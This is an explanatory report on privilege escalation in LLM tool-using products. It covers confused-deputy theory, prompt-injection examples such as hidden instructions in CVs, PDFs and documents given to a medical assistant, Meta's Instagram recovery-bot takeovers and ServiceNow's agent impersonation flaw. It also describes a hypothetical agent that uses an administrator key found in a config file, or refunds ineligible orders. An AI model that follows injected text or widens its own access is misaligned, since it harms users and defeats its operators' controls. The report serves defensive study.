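# Privilege escalation and tool-permission weaknesses in deployed language-model products

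## How language-model products get tools and permissions

A language model takes in text and produces text. A support chatbot with only a model behind it can explain a shop's refund policy, but it cannot issue a refund. Companies therefore connect models to tools, which are functions outside the model that the product lets it call, such as sending email or running a command. An agent is a product in which the model chooses and makes a series of these calls to reach a goal.

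Every useful tool comes with some permission. Software that pays refunds, for example, needs access to the payment system, and anyone who can direct the software can use that access. Privilege escalation means gaining the power to do something without being authorised to do it. In 2025 and 2026, this happened in a number of commercial language-model products, or researchers showed that it could. Often an attacker only had to type a request or leave text where a model would read it, and some cases involved no attacker.

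### One refund from start to finish

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant with two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. A customer, Dana, logs in and writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

The shop's software receives the message and passes it to the model with the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of the two tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular values. Here it requests the order lookup with Dana's order number. Nothing has happened outside the conversation yet. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*.

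The surrounding software, which engineers often call the harness, carries out the tool call. It reads the call, contacts the order database and presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the database accepts as proof of authority. The harness adds the returned order to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces a second tool call for the refund. The harness sends this call to the payment system with another credential, and the payment system issues the refund. The harness then passes the result to the model, which tells Dana that her refund is on its way. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, and its examples of tools include issuing refunds for a lost order.

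Some tools run on the AI company's own servers. Anthropic runs web search and code execution this way, and a customer's software usually receives information about those calls only after they have finished. Instead of building each connection by hand, many products now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under MCP, a server offers tools, and a client inside the product finds and calls them. If the payment company ran the refund tool as an MCP server, Dana's request would cross from one firm's systems into another's. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment already involves more parties than a user and an application, which makes it harder to see who has authorised what.

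### Five places to check access

Dana's refund passes five points at which somebody can stop it.

1. Identity of the requester. Authentication is the check on who is making a request, and in the shop the login does this job. A name or an email address that a customer types into the chat proves nothing, because anyone can type it.

2. Authorisation of the specific call. The login establishes that this is Dana. It does not establish that the order is hers, or that the shop owes her this amount. Some code has to compare the values in the tool call with what Dana may do, and it has to do so each time, since the model may have picked up the order number from anywhere in the conversation. OpenAI advises developers to go further and leave out values that the software already knows. If Dana chose the order from a menu, the refund tool needs no order number from the model, because code can supply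 it.

3. Scope of the credential. Scope is the set of actions and data that a credential allows. A token that can only read orders cannot pay a refund, whatever the model requests. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells clients to request only the scopes they need, and requires servers to refuse tokens that were meant for a different server. Authorisation as a whole is optional in MCP, however, so a product can follow the standard and have none of this.

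4. Approval by a person. An approval prompt puts the tool call in front of somebody who confirms it before it runs. The shop might require a clerk's click for any refund above £100. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a human "should" always be able to deny a call, and the product should show the values before sending them. The protocol leaves the actual design to each product.

5. The sandbox. This is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* separates it neatly from the approval prompt: a sandbox limits what a tool can touch, and approval settles whether one particular call runs. The shop's refund tool talks to a single payment service and hardly needs one. A coding assistant that runs commands on a programmer's laptop needs one badly. MCP servers on a user's own machine run with the same privileges as the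 client that starts them, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends a sandbox with minimal default privileges.

All of these checks sit outside the model. A system prompt that tells the assistant to refund only the customer's own orders is not a reliable authorisation check, though developers may be tempted to treat it as one. The security firm Quarkslab tested this kind of instruction on a purpose-built medical assistant whose tool took a patient number and returned that patient's records. Logged in as one patient, the testers requested another patient's history and got it. They then added a line to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. But when they gave the assistant a document containing hidden instructions, it returned the records again. Changing the tool to compare the patient number with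 the login session stopped the attack. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small one from 2024, so the test is poor evidence of how easily the attack would work on a current model, but the change to the tool works with any model.

### Three forms of escalation

In the simplest form of privilege escalation, a user gains access through the product to data they aren't authorized to see. Suppose a shop's refund code doesn't check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer. If a customer named Dana types a stranger's order number, the assistant gives her the stranger's address. Dana is the attacker, and she needs no technical skill.

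In other cases, an outsider exploits a user's access without ever logging in. The attacker writes instructions in a product review or a delivery note and waits for the assistant to read them while it works for someone with more permissions, such as a clerk who can refund any order. The clerk has done nothing wrong and may never notice.

The model can also use or widen access in ways that nobody intended. For example, a manager might tell the assistant to clear a backlog of complaints, and it refunds several hundred orders that did not qualify. Or the refund tool might return an error, and the model finds an administrator's key in a configuration file and uses it to continue. People could disagree about whether the mass refund is escalation in the strict sense, because the credential permitted every payment. Formal definitions of agent privilege escalation have to settle whether the limit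 is what the credential allows or what its owner intended.

Real incidents can combine these forms. For example, a model might follow instructions in an outsider's text and widen its own access while doing so.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer scientists worked out much of the relevant theory in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, Saltzer (1973) stated the rule that every program should get only the privileges it needs for its job, and credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. (Multics was an early operating system that let many users share one computer.) In 1975 Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule to users, in what became a standard paper on computer protection. For the shop, least privilege means giving the lookup tool a read-only credential and the refund tool a credential that can only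 return money to the original card.

The rule is useful because it limits damage whether the cause is a bug, an intruder or an unexpected action by the model. But any customer may write in about any order, so the refund tool needs permission to refund any order. Restricting its credential further would break the tool, and even with the restricted credential it can still refund the wrong person.

Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same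 directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse files in its own directory either, because some users have legitimate access to that directory. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to indicate which one it was using for which file.

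Security engineers now call such a program a confused deputy. It has legitimate access, and someone without that access gets the program to use it for them. This is possible because of ambient authority, meaning access that a program can use on every request, whoever makes it. The shop's refund tool is in the same position as the compiler. The tool's credential covers every order, and the order number, like the name of the billing file, is just a name somebody supplied. The payment system checks the shop's credential and finds it valid.

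Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to state which authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may have access to the object named on it. If users had needed to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, a user without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed output there. OpenAI's advice to let code supply the order number partly achieves this for the shop, because the choice of order and the permission to refund it then both come from Dana's session. Where a tool must accept an identifier from the model, such as a shopping cart number, the MCP documentation warns that the identifier "is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the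 caller's right to it on every call.

A confused deputy problem can arise in these products even when the language model plays no part in it. The MCP security guidance describes a server that connects many client programs to an outside service and uses the same fixed identity for all of them. Once a user has consented to that identity, a hostile client can exploit the earlier consent because the server does not keep and check a record of which clients the user has approved.

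### Prompt injection

Language models can become confused deputies in a new way, through prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in an outsider's text that it was given as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model approves it.

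The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, Dana's message and the delivery note as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same failure "instruction boundary collapse" and lists it among six basic faults in agent design.

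AI companies have responded by training models to rank their instructions, with the system prompt above the user and the user above whatever a tool returns. This helps a good deal. When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way, its score on conflicts between the system prompt and the user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, though its score on conflicts between the system prompt and the developer stayed at 0.86. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Attacks in text that arrives through tools remain harder to stop. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*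 (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat and noticeably more often when the attack came through outside content.

A learned ranking is still less reliable than an access rule. The rule in Quarkslab's repaired tool compares two numbers, and no choice of words in the conversation changes the result. A learned ranking holds for most wordings, but an attacker can keep looking for one where it fails. A 2% failure rate would be very good for a spam filter, but it is too high for guarding a payment account. The programmer Willison (2026), writing about a trial in which 6,000 attempts had failed, accepted that training had made these attacks much harder but still advised against any deployment where one success could do irreversible damage.

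The ranking also depends on the harness labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the harness rebuilds low-ranked content at a higher instruction level. Even a model that ranks instructions perfectly would then follow the attacker's text, because the harness has presented it as coming from someone authorized to give instructions.

This has led to interest in defences outside the model. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) lists several, including CaMeL, a system that restricts how untrusted data can influence which actions run. David C relays a simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the shop, the refund tool would switch off whenever the assistant was processing a stranger's delivery note. This makes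 the assistant somewhat less convenient, which may be hard to accept in a product whose whole purpose is to act on incoming mail.

Ordinary credential checks do not cover this gap. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale imagines a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. Every credential used is valid and narrow in scope, but nobody requested either action. Kale would split such changes into a draft and a separate confirmation, so that the check applies to the specific call.

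### How the cases were chosen

Each case in the following sections concerns a real product and has a named flaw or incident, with a primary account from the vendor, the people who found the flaw or someone it affected. Quarkslab's medical assistant does not qualify because nobody outside the laboratory ever used it.

The cases provide different kinds of evidence. When attackers exploited a flaw, there were victims, and sometimes a count of them is available. A researcher's demonstration shows that a check was missing and that the attack worked under test conditions, but not that anyone was harmed. Accidents involve real losses but no attacker, and the main account often comes from the person who lost the data, while the vendor's records are not public. Somebody noticed and chose to publish each of these cases, so they can show how these products fail but can't be used to estimate how often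 they do.

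## Meta's support assistant and the hijacked Instagram accounts

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support tool to send password resets to email addresses that they controlled. Meta counted up to 20,225 affected accounts. The attackers made their requests directly and did not need to hide instructions in a document or exploit somebody else's session.

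### From rollout to shutdown

Meta first tested the assistant on Facebook in December 2025. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), it would help people recover accounts, update settings and manage their profiles. On 19 March 2026 the company released it on Facebook and Instagram wherever the Meta AI chatbot was available.

The first press report of the attacks, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, describes the March release as giving all accounts access to an assistant that could reset passwords. The announcement was somewhat narrower. Meta (2026) listed password resets as something the assistant could do on Facebook and "in the future, on Instagram". But the company had also started offering the assistant, in selected cases in the US and Canada, to people locked out of Facebook or Instagram. Account recovery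 is hardest to do safely for these users because they cannot prove who they are by logging in.

The Maine attorney general's office lists 17 April as the date of the breach. Attackers may have known about the flaw earlier. Quartz (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that people were discussing it on Telegram in March, the month of the rollout. It is unclear whether anyone used it successfully then.

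The method became widely known on Sunday, 31 May, when videos of it spread through several Telegram channels. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders posted pro-Iranian images that weekend on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media also lists the retailer Sephora as a victim. Meta agrees that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputes that the attackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The stolen names had a resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to the Telegram account behind one video, but nobody else has confirmed that figure.

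Meta says it discovered the flaw on 31 May, switched off the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links the tool had generated. On 5 June it sent notices to state attorneys general, the officials who receive data breach reports in many US states.

### The missing email check

Websites usually handle a forgotten password by sending a link to the email address already on the account. Only the owner should be able to open that mailbox, so following the link serves as authentication. This works only if the website chooses where the link goes.

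The person requesting a reset link could choose where it was sent. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta explains that its system "did not properly verify" that the email address a requester gave matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected an unfamiliar address, but it sent the link there, so an attacker could open it without access to the account owner's email.

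This is a confused deputy in almost the same form as Hardy's compiler. The recovery system needed authority to reset many accounts, since any owner might get locked out, and it used that authority on whichever account the requester named. As with Quarkslab's medical assistant, the fix is code that compares what the requester supplied with information the company already has.

Reporters describe the exchange slightly differently from Meta. In the videos that 404 Media and Krebs on Security saw, the attacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account, and a one-time code then arrives at that address. Meta mentions only a reset link going to the wrong place. The difference affects the fix. If the assistant could add an address to an account, the attacker's address would already be on file and would pass a later check that it matched the account. The check has to use the addresses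 that were on file before the conversation began. Meta has promised to check against "existing account information" before any reset starts, which should be enough if a newly added address does not count as existing.

The attackers also appear to have disguised their location so that they seemed to be connecting from near the account owner's home. Meta had said in December that its systems were getting better at recognising users' familiar locations and devices, but it is not publicly known whether a plausible location helped the attackers. Location is weak evidence of identity, since anyone can rent a connection in another city.

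### The dispute over the cause

Many press reports said that the attackers had tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help and as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff. But Meta wrote in its letter that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". One article, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, describes hackers repeatedly tricking the chatbot and then quotes Meta's explanation at length.

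The evidence for the first version comes mostly from the attackers' videos and screenshots. iDrop News' *Meta AI Tricked Into Handing Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts* reports that TechCrunch checked the public mailbox visible in one video and confirmed that the verification code had arrived. But a video of a chat doesn't show how the system processed the request. The model may have judged the request genuine, or it may have just passed the address to other code that was supposed to make that judgment.

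Meta knows which of these happened, but a bug would reflect better on it than a decision to let a chatbot give away accounts. Its explanation comes from a company lawyer, in a document that victims could later quote in court, and Meta has published no code or logs that would show whether it is correct. Still, the explanation fits the videos reasonably well. Reporters describe a short, polite request with no elaborate story and no attempt to override the assistant's instructions. Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a function that allowed a takeover in one step.

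If the press version is right and the model could have refused, a more cautious model would have stopped some attacks, perhaps most. But it would still have had to tell thieves from locked-out owners by what they typed, and a thief who was refused could open a new chat and try again. Even if the model rarely made mistakes, attackers who could try thousands of usernames would still take many accounts.

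If Meta's explanation is correct, the model's caution matters much less. Meta has not said whether the model saw the address on file. If it didn't, it had nothing to compare with the new address and could protect accounts only by refusing resets in general, including those for real owners. If it did, a careful model might have noticed the mismatch and stopped. The check in code would have blocked the reset whatever the model did.

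Meta's explanation of the mechanism therefore seems more likely, but "functioned as intended" is too favorable a description. The company had opened account recovery to anyone who could start a chat and relied on a check that did not work for at least six weeks.

The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the requester's identity first. That is plausible, but people have long talked human agents into the same mistake, which is the starting point of Goldin's comparison. A stronger point is that nobody at Meta had a chance to notice. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) found that no employee or contractor took part in the chat. A person handling these requests might well have become suspicious after a few dozen.

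### Whether this was an AI failure

The failure was arguably not specific to language models. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links to the attackers, and a better language model would not have fixed the bug. Programmers could make the mistake of letting a requester choose where the proof of identity is sent long before chatbots existed.

On the other hand, the bug seems to have reached users through the AI product. Meta says disabling the tool removed the vulnerable code path from production. If so, Instagram's ordinary recovery page presumably did not use that path, and these accounts would have been safer if Meta had never launched the tool. Meta had also promoted its assistant for acting on requests, typically in under five seconds, whereas older help pages only gave advice.

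The Instagram case is probably best described as a failure of access control in an AI product, with little sign that the model's judgement was the main problem. In this it differs from a March 2026 incident in which an in-house Meta agent exposed user data to people without authorisation. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions that incident. A company that treats the Instagram case as a model failure may train the model to be more suspicious without adding the missing check. Treating it as an ordinary bug also has a drawback, because companies are connecting chat windows to internal functions, some of which may have been written for trusted callers, and somebody needs to check what a stranger could do through each new connection.

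### How many accounts

The figure of 20,225 comes from Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) and includes 30 people in Maine. Meta's letter to Nebraska reports another 37 there. According to the letter, Meta counted an account if someone had reset its password through the tool, it did not use two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone), and an unauthorised person had likely accessed it.

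Meta calls the Nebraska number an upper bound because some of those resets may have come from owners who were really locked out. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the total, but the article in this week in security says Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people, which turns an upper limit into a lower one. However, the total excludes accounts where an attacker changed the password but two-factor authentication blocked the login, even though their owners had to deal with a changed password.

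It is unclear whether the figure covers only the United States. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) says it does but gives no basis for the claim. The Maine form asks for the total number of people affected, including Maine residents, and does not limit the count to the United States. A rough calculation suggests that the figure may include other countries. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population and had 67 of the affected accounts. If the rest of the country were affected at the same rate, the national total would be around 6,700, a third of what Meta reported. However, two small states are a poor sample, and owners of valuable usernames may be concentrated in other states. Meta had also said in March that login help was starting in the US and Canada, which suggests that most of the affected accounts were North American.

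Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a larger number. It appeared on 10 June, five days after Meta's notices. The larger number may include resets that two-factor authentication made useless, but this is a guess. The official filing is the better source for now.

These numbers don't measure how much the intruders read or copied. Meta says they could have reached data including direct messages, contact details, dates of birth and linked services, but that it doesn't know what personal information, if any, they accessed. The best-documented harms are defaced profiles and owners losing control of their accounts.

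### Two-factor authentication

Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication protected users. On 1 June, Tangermann wrote that changing the email address allowed hackers to complete two-factor authentication. CPO Magazine cites victims who said that the chatbot had bypassed it. On 5 June, Meta wrote that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

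The attackers who released the video agreed with Meta, saying that their method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication, a broader term that includes two-factor authentication. They had no obvious reason to understate what they could do, so this is fairly good evidence. Some of the confusion may come from the one-time code in the videos, which looks like a two-factor code. That code went to the attacker's mailbox as part of the reset and did not replace the second proof required to log in to a protected account.

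Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, said, however, that somebody took over a secondary account of hers, which had a four-letter username, even though two-factor authentication was on. Android Authority reports that this happened after Meta announced the fix, so the intruder may have used another method. Meta's total of 20,225 does not show whether the attack also worked on accounts with two-factor authentication, because Meta counted only accounts without it.

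### After the announced fix

On Monday 1 June, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had fixed the problem. More users reported hijacked accounts on Tuesday, and members of a Telegram channel where the method had circulated told each other it still worked. TechCrunch saw them advertising apparently stolen usernames, but cautioned that the accounts might not all have been hijacked the same way. People selling stolen usernames also have a reason to exaggerate what they can still do, and some owners may only have noticed on Tuesday that they had lost an account days earlier.

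Android Authority relayed a more specific claim from users that Meta had removed access to the flaw from the visible part of the product but left the underlying system unchanged. Meta's letter partly supports this. The company says it took the vulnerable code path out of production on 31 May, which should have ended the attacks, but that it "will" correct the email check before relaunching the tool. So on 5 June the tool was off and the check still needed repair. That is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but most people would not quite call the flaw "fixed" at that point.

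Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human, and one quoted by CPO Magazine had spent six hours trying while the support AI supplied four broken links. The problem predates the assistant. A proposed class action from 2024, which ClassAction.org describes in *Meta Platforms Sued Over ‘Repeated Failure’ to Protect Facebook Accounts*, accused the company of leaving hacked users with no way to regain their accounts. Meta built the assistant partly to shorten such waits, and in December it had reported that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year.

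Meta blocked access to the accounts it identified until their owners authenticated again, and told the owners to reset their passwords. It also promised to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. Its entry in Maine lists 19 June as the date for formally notifying users, although Instagram had warned some of them in the first days of the month. Meta did not offer identity theft protection.

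No lawsuit or official inquiry about this incident appears to be public so far. ClassActionU has invited affected users to come forward for a possible class action. At the end of June, Meta again asked a US court to dismiss a separate case involving Facebook users whom hackers had locked out (MLex, *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions*, 2026).

Meta paused only the recovery tool and kept the wider assistant running. In September 2026, Meta's product page still listed secure password resets as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram", along with help for logged-out users in selected US and Canadian cases. The wording closely follows the March announcement and doesn't mention the breach, so the page may be out of date. It doesn't make clear whether the Instagram recovery tool has returned or whether Meta has finished repairing the check.

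## ServiceNow's AI agents and the administrator impersonation flaw

In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, told the software company ServiceNow that an outsider could become an administrator of its customers' systems. The attacker needed an existing administrator's email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. Part of the problem resembled the missing email check at Meta, but impersonating an administrator gave an attacker little on its own. The impersonation became dangerous because ServiceNow had also supplied an AI agent that could write to any table in the system.

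### From scripted chatbot to AI agents

Large organisations use ServiceNow to run their internal services. Employees use it to report broken laptops and order equipment, and other staff use it to handle those requests. AppOmni (2025), in a press release for one of its own products, said that ServiceNow had 8,400 customer organisations and that 85% of the Fortune 500 used it. Each customer has its own installation, called an instance.

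The platform's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what a user wants and runs a matching "topic", a workflow that a developer has built in advance, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Users can't get it to do anything outside these workflows. Companies can connect Virtual Agent to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can file tickets without logging in to ServiceNow.

ServiceNow released its AI agents in March 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*. They take an objective in ordinary language, plan the steps and call tools that look up, create or change records. ServiceNow connected them to Virtual Agent and let other companies' agents send them requests.

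Customers were supposed to control where each agent could run. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* describes how to turn an agent on for Virtual Agent, select the assistants in which users can find it, and specify which user roles can access it.

### One secret and an email address

When Virtual Agent receives a message from outside, ServiceNow has to identify both the program sending it and the person using that program.

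The program identifies itself with a fixed secret that works like a password. AppOmni found that ServiceNow had shipped its new agent connections with the same secret in every customer's instance. Anyone who learned it from one instance could use it to contact any other instance where those connections were active.

ServiceNow identified the person through account linking, a feature that matches a user of an outside service to a ServiceNow account. For the agent connections, this required only an email address. Because the secret was the same everywhere, an attacker could supply any employee's address, and ServiceNow would treat the rest of the conversation as that employee's. The attacker didn't need the employee's password or second login factor. ServiceNow had an option to require a second factor for account linking, but these connections didn't use it. The designers may have assumed that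 a program holding the secret had already authenticated its users, which would be reasonable if only trusted programs held it.

Comparing the requester's address with the one on file would have stopped the attack at Meta. It wouldn't have helped ServiceNow, because the attacker supplied the correct address and ServiceNow had no proof that the sender owned it.

### What impersonation alone allowed

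Costello called the risk from these two mistakes "relatively minimal". An attacker could send messages as anyone in the company, but ServiceNow sent the replies to an address fixed in advance, so the attacker would never see them. The best use Costello found was a form of phishing, in which the attacker has Virtual Agent pass a message to a human support worker, who might believe it came from the administrator and follow its instructions.

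The risk presumably varied between customers. An impostor might also have been able to start some of a company's scripted topics, and a few companies may have built topics with serious effects. But each topic did only what its developer had planned, and the attacker would not have seen the results.

### How an example agent produced an administrator

Two further weaknesses made the impersonation much more useful to an attacker. The first was a route to the agents that bypassed the normal controls. ServiceNow had built an interface, protected by a login, through which outside agents could send requests. The interface converted each request into a Virtual Agent message, and an internal topic then started the ServiceNow agent. Costello found that he could reach the same topic through Virtual Agent's own interface, which did not require that login. The topic would start any active agent that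 the apparent user had permission to run, even if nobody had made the agent available in that channel. Most people had believed that, except during testing, an agent could run only where somebody had deployed it.

The second was Record Management, an example agent that ServiceNow supplied with its AI application. It had a tool that could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts as records in one table and the roles those users hold as records in another, so the tool could create a new user and make that user an administrator. In a test, Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent do both. Costello then set a password for the new account through the ordinary forgotten-password page and logged in with full access.

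The agent also made it possible to carry out the attack without seeing any replies. To give the new account a role, the attacker needed an identifier that ServiceNow generated when it created the account. Someone sending fixed commands without seeing the results would probably have got stuck there, but the agent had just created the account, so it had the identifier and could use it in the next step. One-way communication is a much weaker protection when the software receiving the commands can work out the remaining steps itself.

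The identity flaw and the agent would each have been much less serious alone. If ServiceNow had authenticated people properly, only real administrators could have used the agent to appoint administrators, which they can already do. An impostor could have done no more than file tickets in someone else's name if the available agents had been limited to filing tickets. Together, the flaw and the agent gave a stranger control of the whole instance. The attack worked in much the same way against every affected customer because the example agent and the administrator role had the same identifiers everywhere.

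ServiceNow's agents run by default with the permissions of whoever starts them, whereas Hardy's compiler had permissions of its own. The Record Management agent could therefore do nothing that the real administrator couldn't. The error came earlier, when account linking attached a stranger's conversation to the administrator's account. The language model's judgement mattered little, because administrators create accounts all the time and even a cautious model would have had little reason to refuse a plain request that seemed to come from one.

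ServiceNow could have limited the agent even without fixing the identity check. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, describes role filtering, a setting that lets an agent's builder list the roles the agent may inherit from a user. An agent meant for handling tickets would then run without the administrator role, even when an administrator started it. If Record Management had worked this way, it presumably could not have created the new administrator, no matter who asked.

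### The approval prompt

The Record Management agent paused for confirmation before creating the account and again before assigning the role. Its tool for creating records was set to "supervised", which means that the tool needs a person's input while it runs. Customers can instead set a tool to "autonomous", which lets it run without that input (ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* explains both settings).

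But the agent asked the person in the conversation, who was the attacker, to approve the action. The attacker couldn't see the question but could still send a confirmation. An approval prompt like this can let users stop an action when the model has misunderstood them, but it doesn't stop an impostor, who will approve the action. The prompt would have helped if ServiceNow had sent it to the real administrator or required a fresh login before accepting the answer.

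### Disclosure and repair

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts and gave patches to partners and to customers who run their own. The company replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent.

The public learned of the flaw on 12 January 2026. Until then, ServiceNow had kept a short advisory on a customer portal. Costello told The Stack that, according to ServiceNow, the delay gave customers with their own installations time to update. ServiceNow had reserved a CVE number, the flaw's identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, on 28 October, two days before the fix. The Stack describes the number as assigned belatedly, but only its publication was late. The delay seems defensible, since publishing earlier would have alerted attackers to systems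 that were still vulnerable.

ServiceNow wrote the official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), and rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.8, using an older version of the scoring system. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the example agent well but is an odd label for a shared secret and an unproven email address. The company's written description covers an outsider impersonating a user but not the agent's broad tool, so a reader needs both the classification and the description to understand what went wrong.

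There are no known victims. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow told customers it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 January. This is fairly reassuring but not conclusive, because an intruder's actions would probably have appeared in the logs under an administrator's name, and ServiceNow may have had little visibility into the instances that customers host themselves. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) includes an exploitation score of about 53% from November 2026, but that is a statistical forecast of attacks, not evidence that one has been observed.

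ServiceNow had a security incident in June 2026, when somebody apparently exploited a bug in one of its interfaces to access customer data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, notes that the company disclosed little about it. No public information connects the incident to the flaw that Costello found.

Costello described the October changes as "point-in-time fixes". They stopped the demonstrated attack, but Costello mentions no change to the rule that accepted an email address or to the internal topic that started agents. Customers can also build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. Costello recommended requiring a second factor for account linking, reviewing new agents before anyone uses them, and switching off old ones. Switching off old agents matters because the hidden route worked on any active agent, including those a customer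 had never deployed.

It isn't entirely clear what happened to Record Management. AppOmni reported in January that ServiceNow had removed the agent from customers' systems, but ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* documentation, available in August 2026, still lists an agent of that name with a tool for creating records. In November 2025, AppOmni wrote that the agent worked only on tables of tasks, such as support tickets, but in January it wrote that the agent could create records in any table. The January test created a user and assigned a role, so the tool was not limited to tickets at that time. The agent in the later documentation may be a narrower replacement, or the page may be out of date.

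### Was it the most severe AI flaw yet?

AppOmni called the flaw "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date", but didn't compare it with any others. The claim also helps AppOmni sell its products. The company makes security software for platforms like ServiceNow, and its article on the flaw promotes AgentGuard, which monitors ServiceNow's agents. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the flaw itself, since ServiceNow credited Costello with finding it and rated it critical.

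The claim has decent support. The attacker needed no account and gained complete control, and the same method worked against many organisations that hold sensitive data. Nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers use the two affected applications.

The severity score is weaker support for AppOmni's claim. In August 2026 ServiceNow patched three other flaws that all had the maximum rating (Arghire, 2026, *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*). These came after AppOmni made its claim and were apparently not agent flaws, so they don't refute it, but they show that very high scores are not especially rare even at one vendor. The Instagram takeovers a few months later clearly did more documented harm. The ServiceNow flaw was probably among the most dangerous published in an AI product by January 2026, but AppOmni hasn't shown that it was the worst.

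### Agents that recruited other agents

AppOmni had reported a different problem with the same agents on 19 November 2025, the day it launched AgentGuard. ServiceNow's agents can ask one another for help. If an agent can't finish a task, software called the orchestrator looks for another agent on the same team that can. AppOmni found that when a customer deployed agents to the same chatbot, ServiceNow automatically put them on one team and marked each as available to the others. Many administrators didn't realise this.

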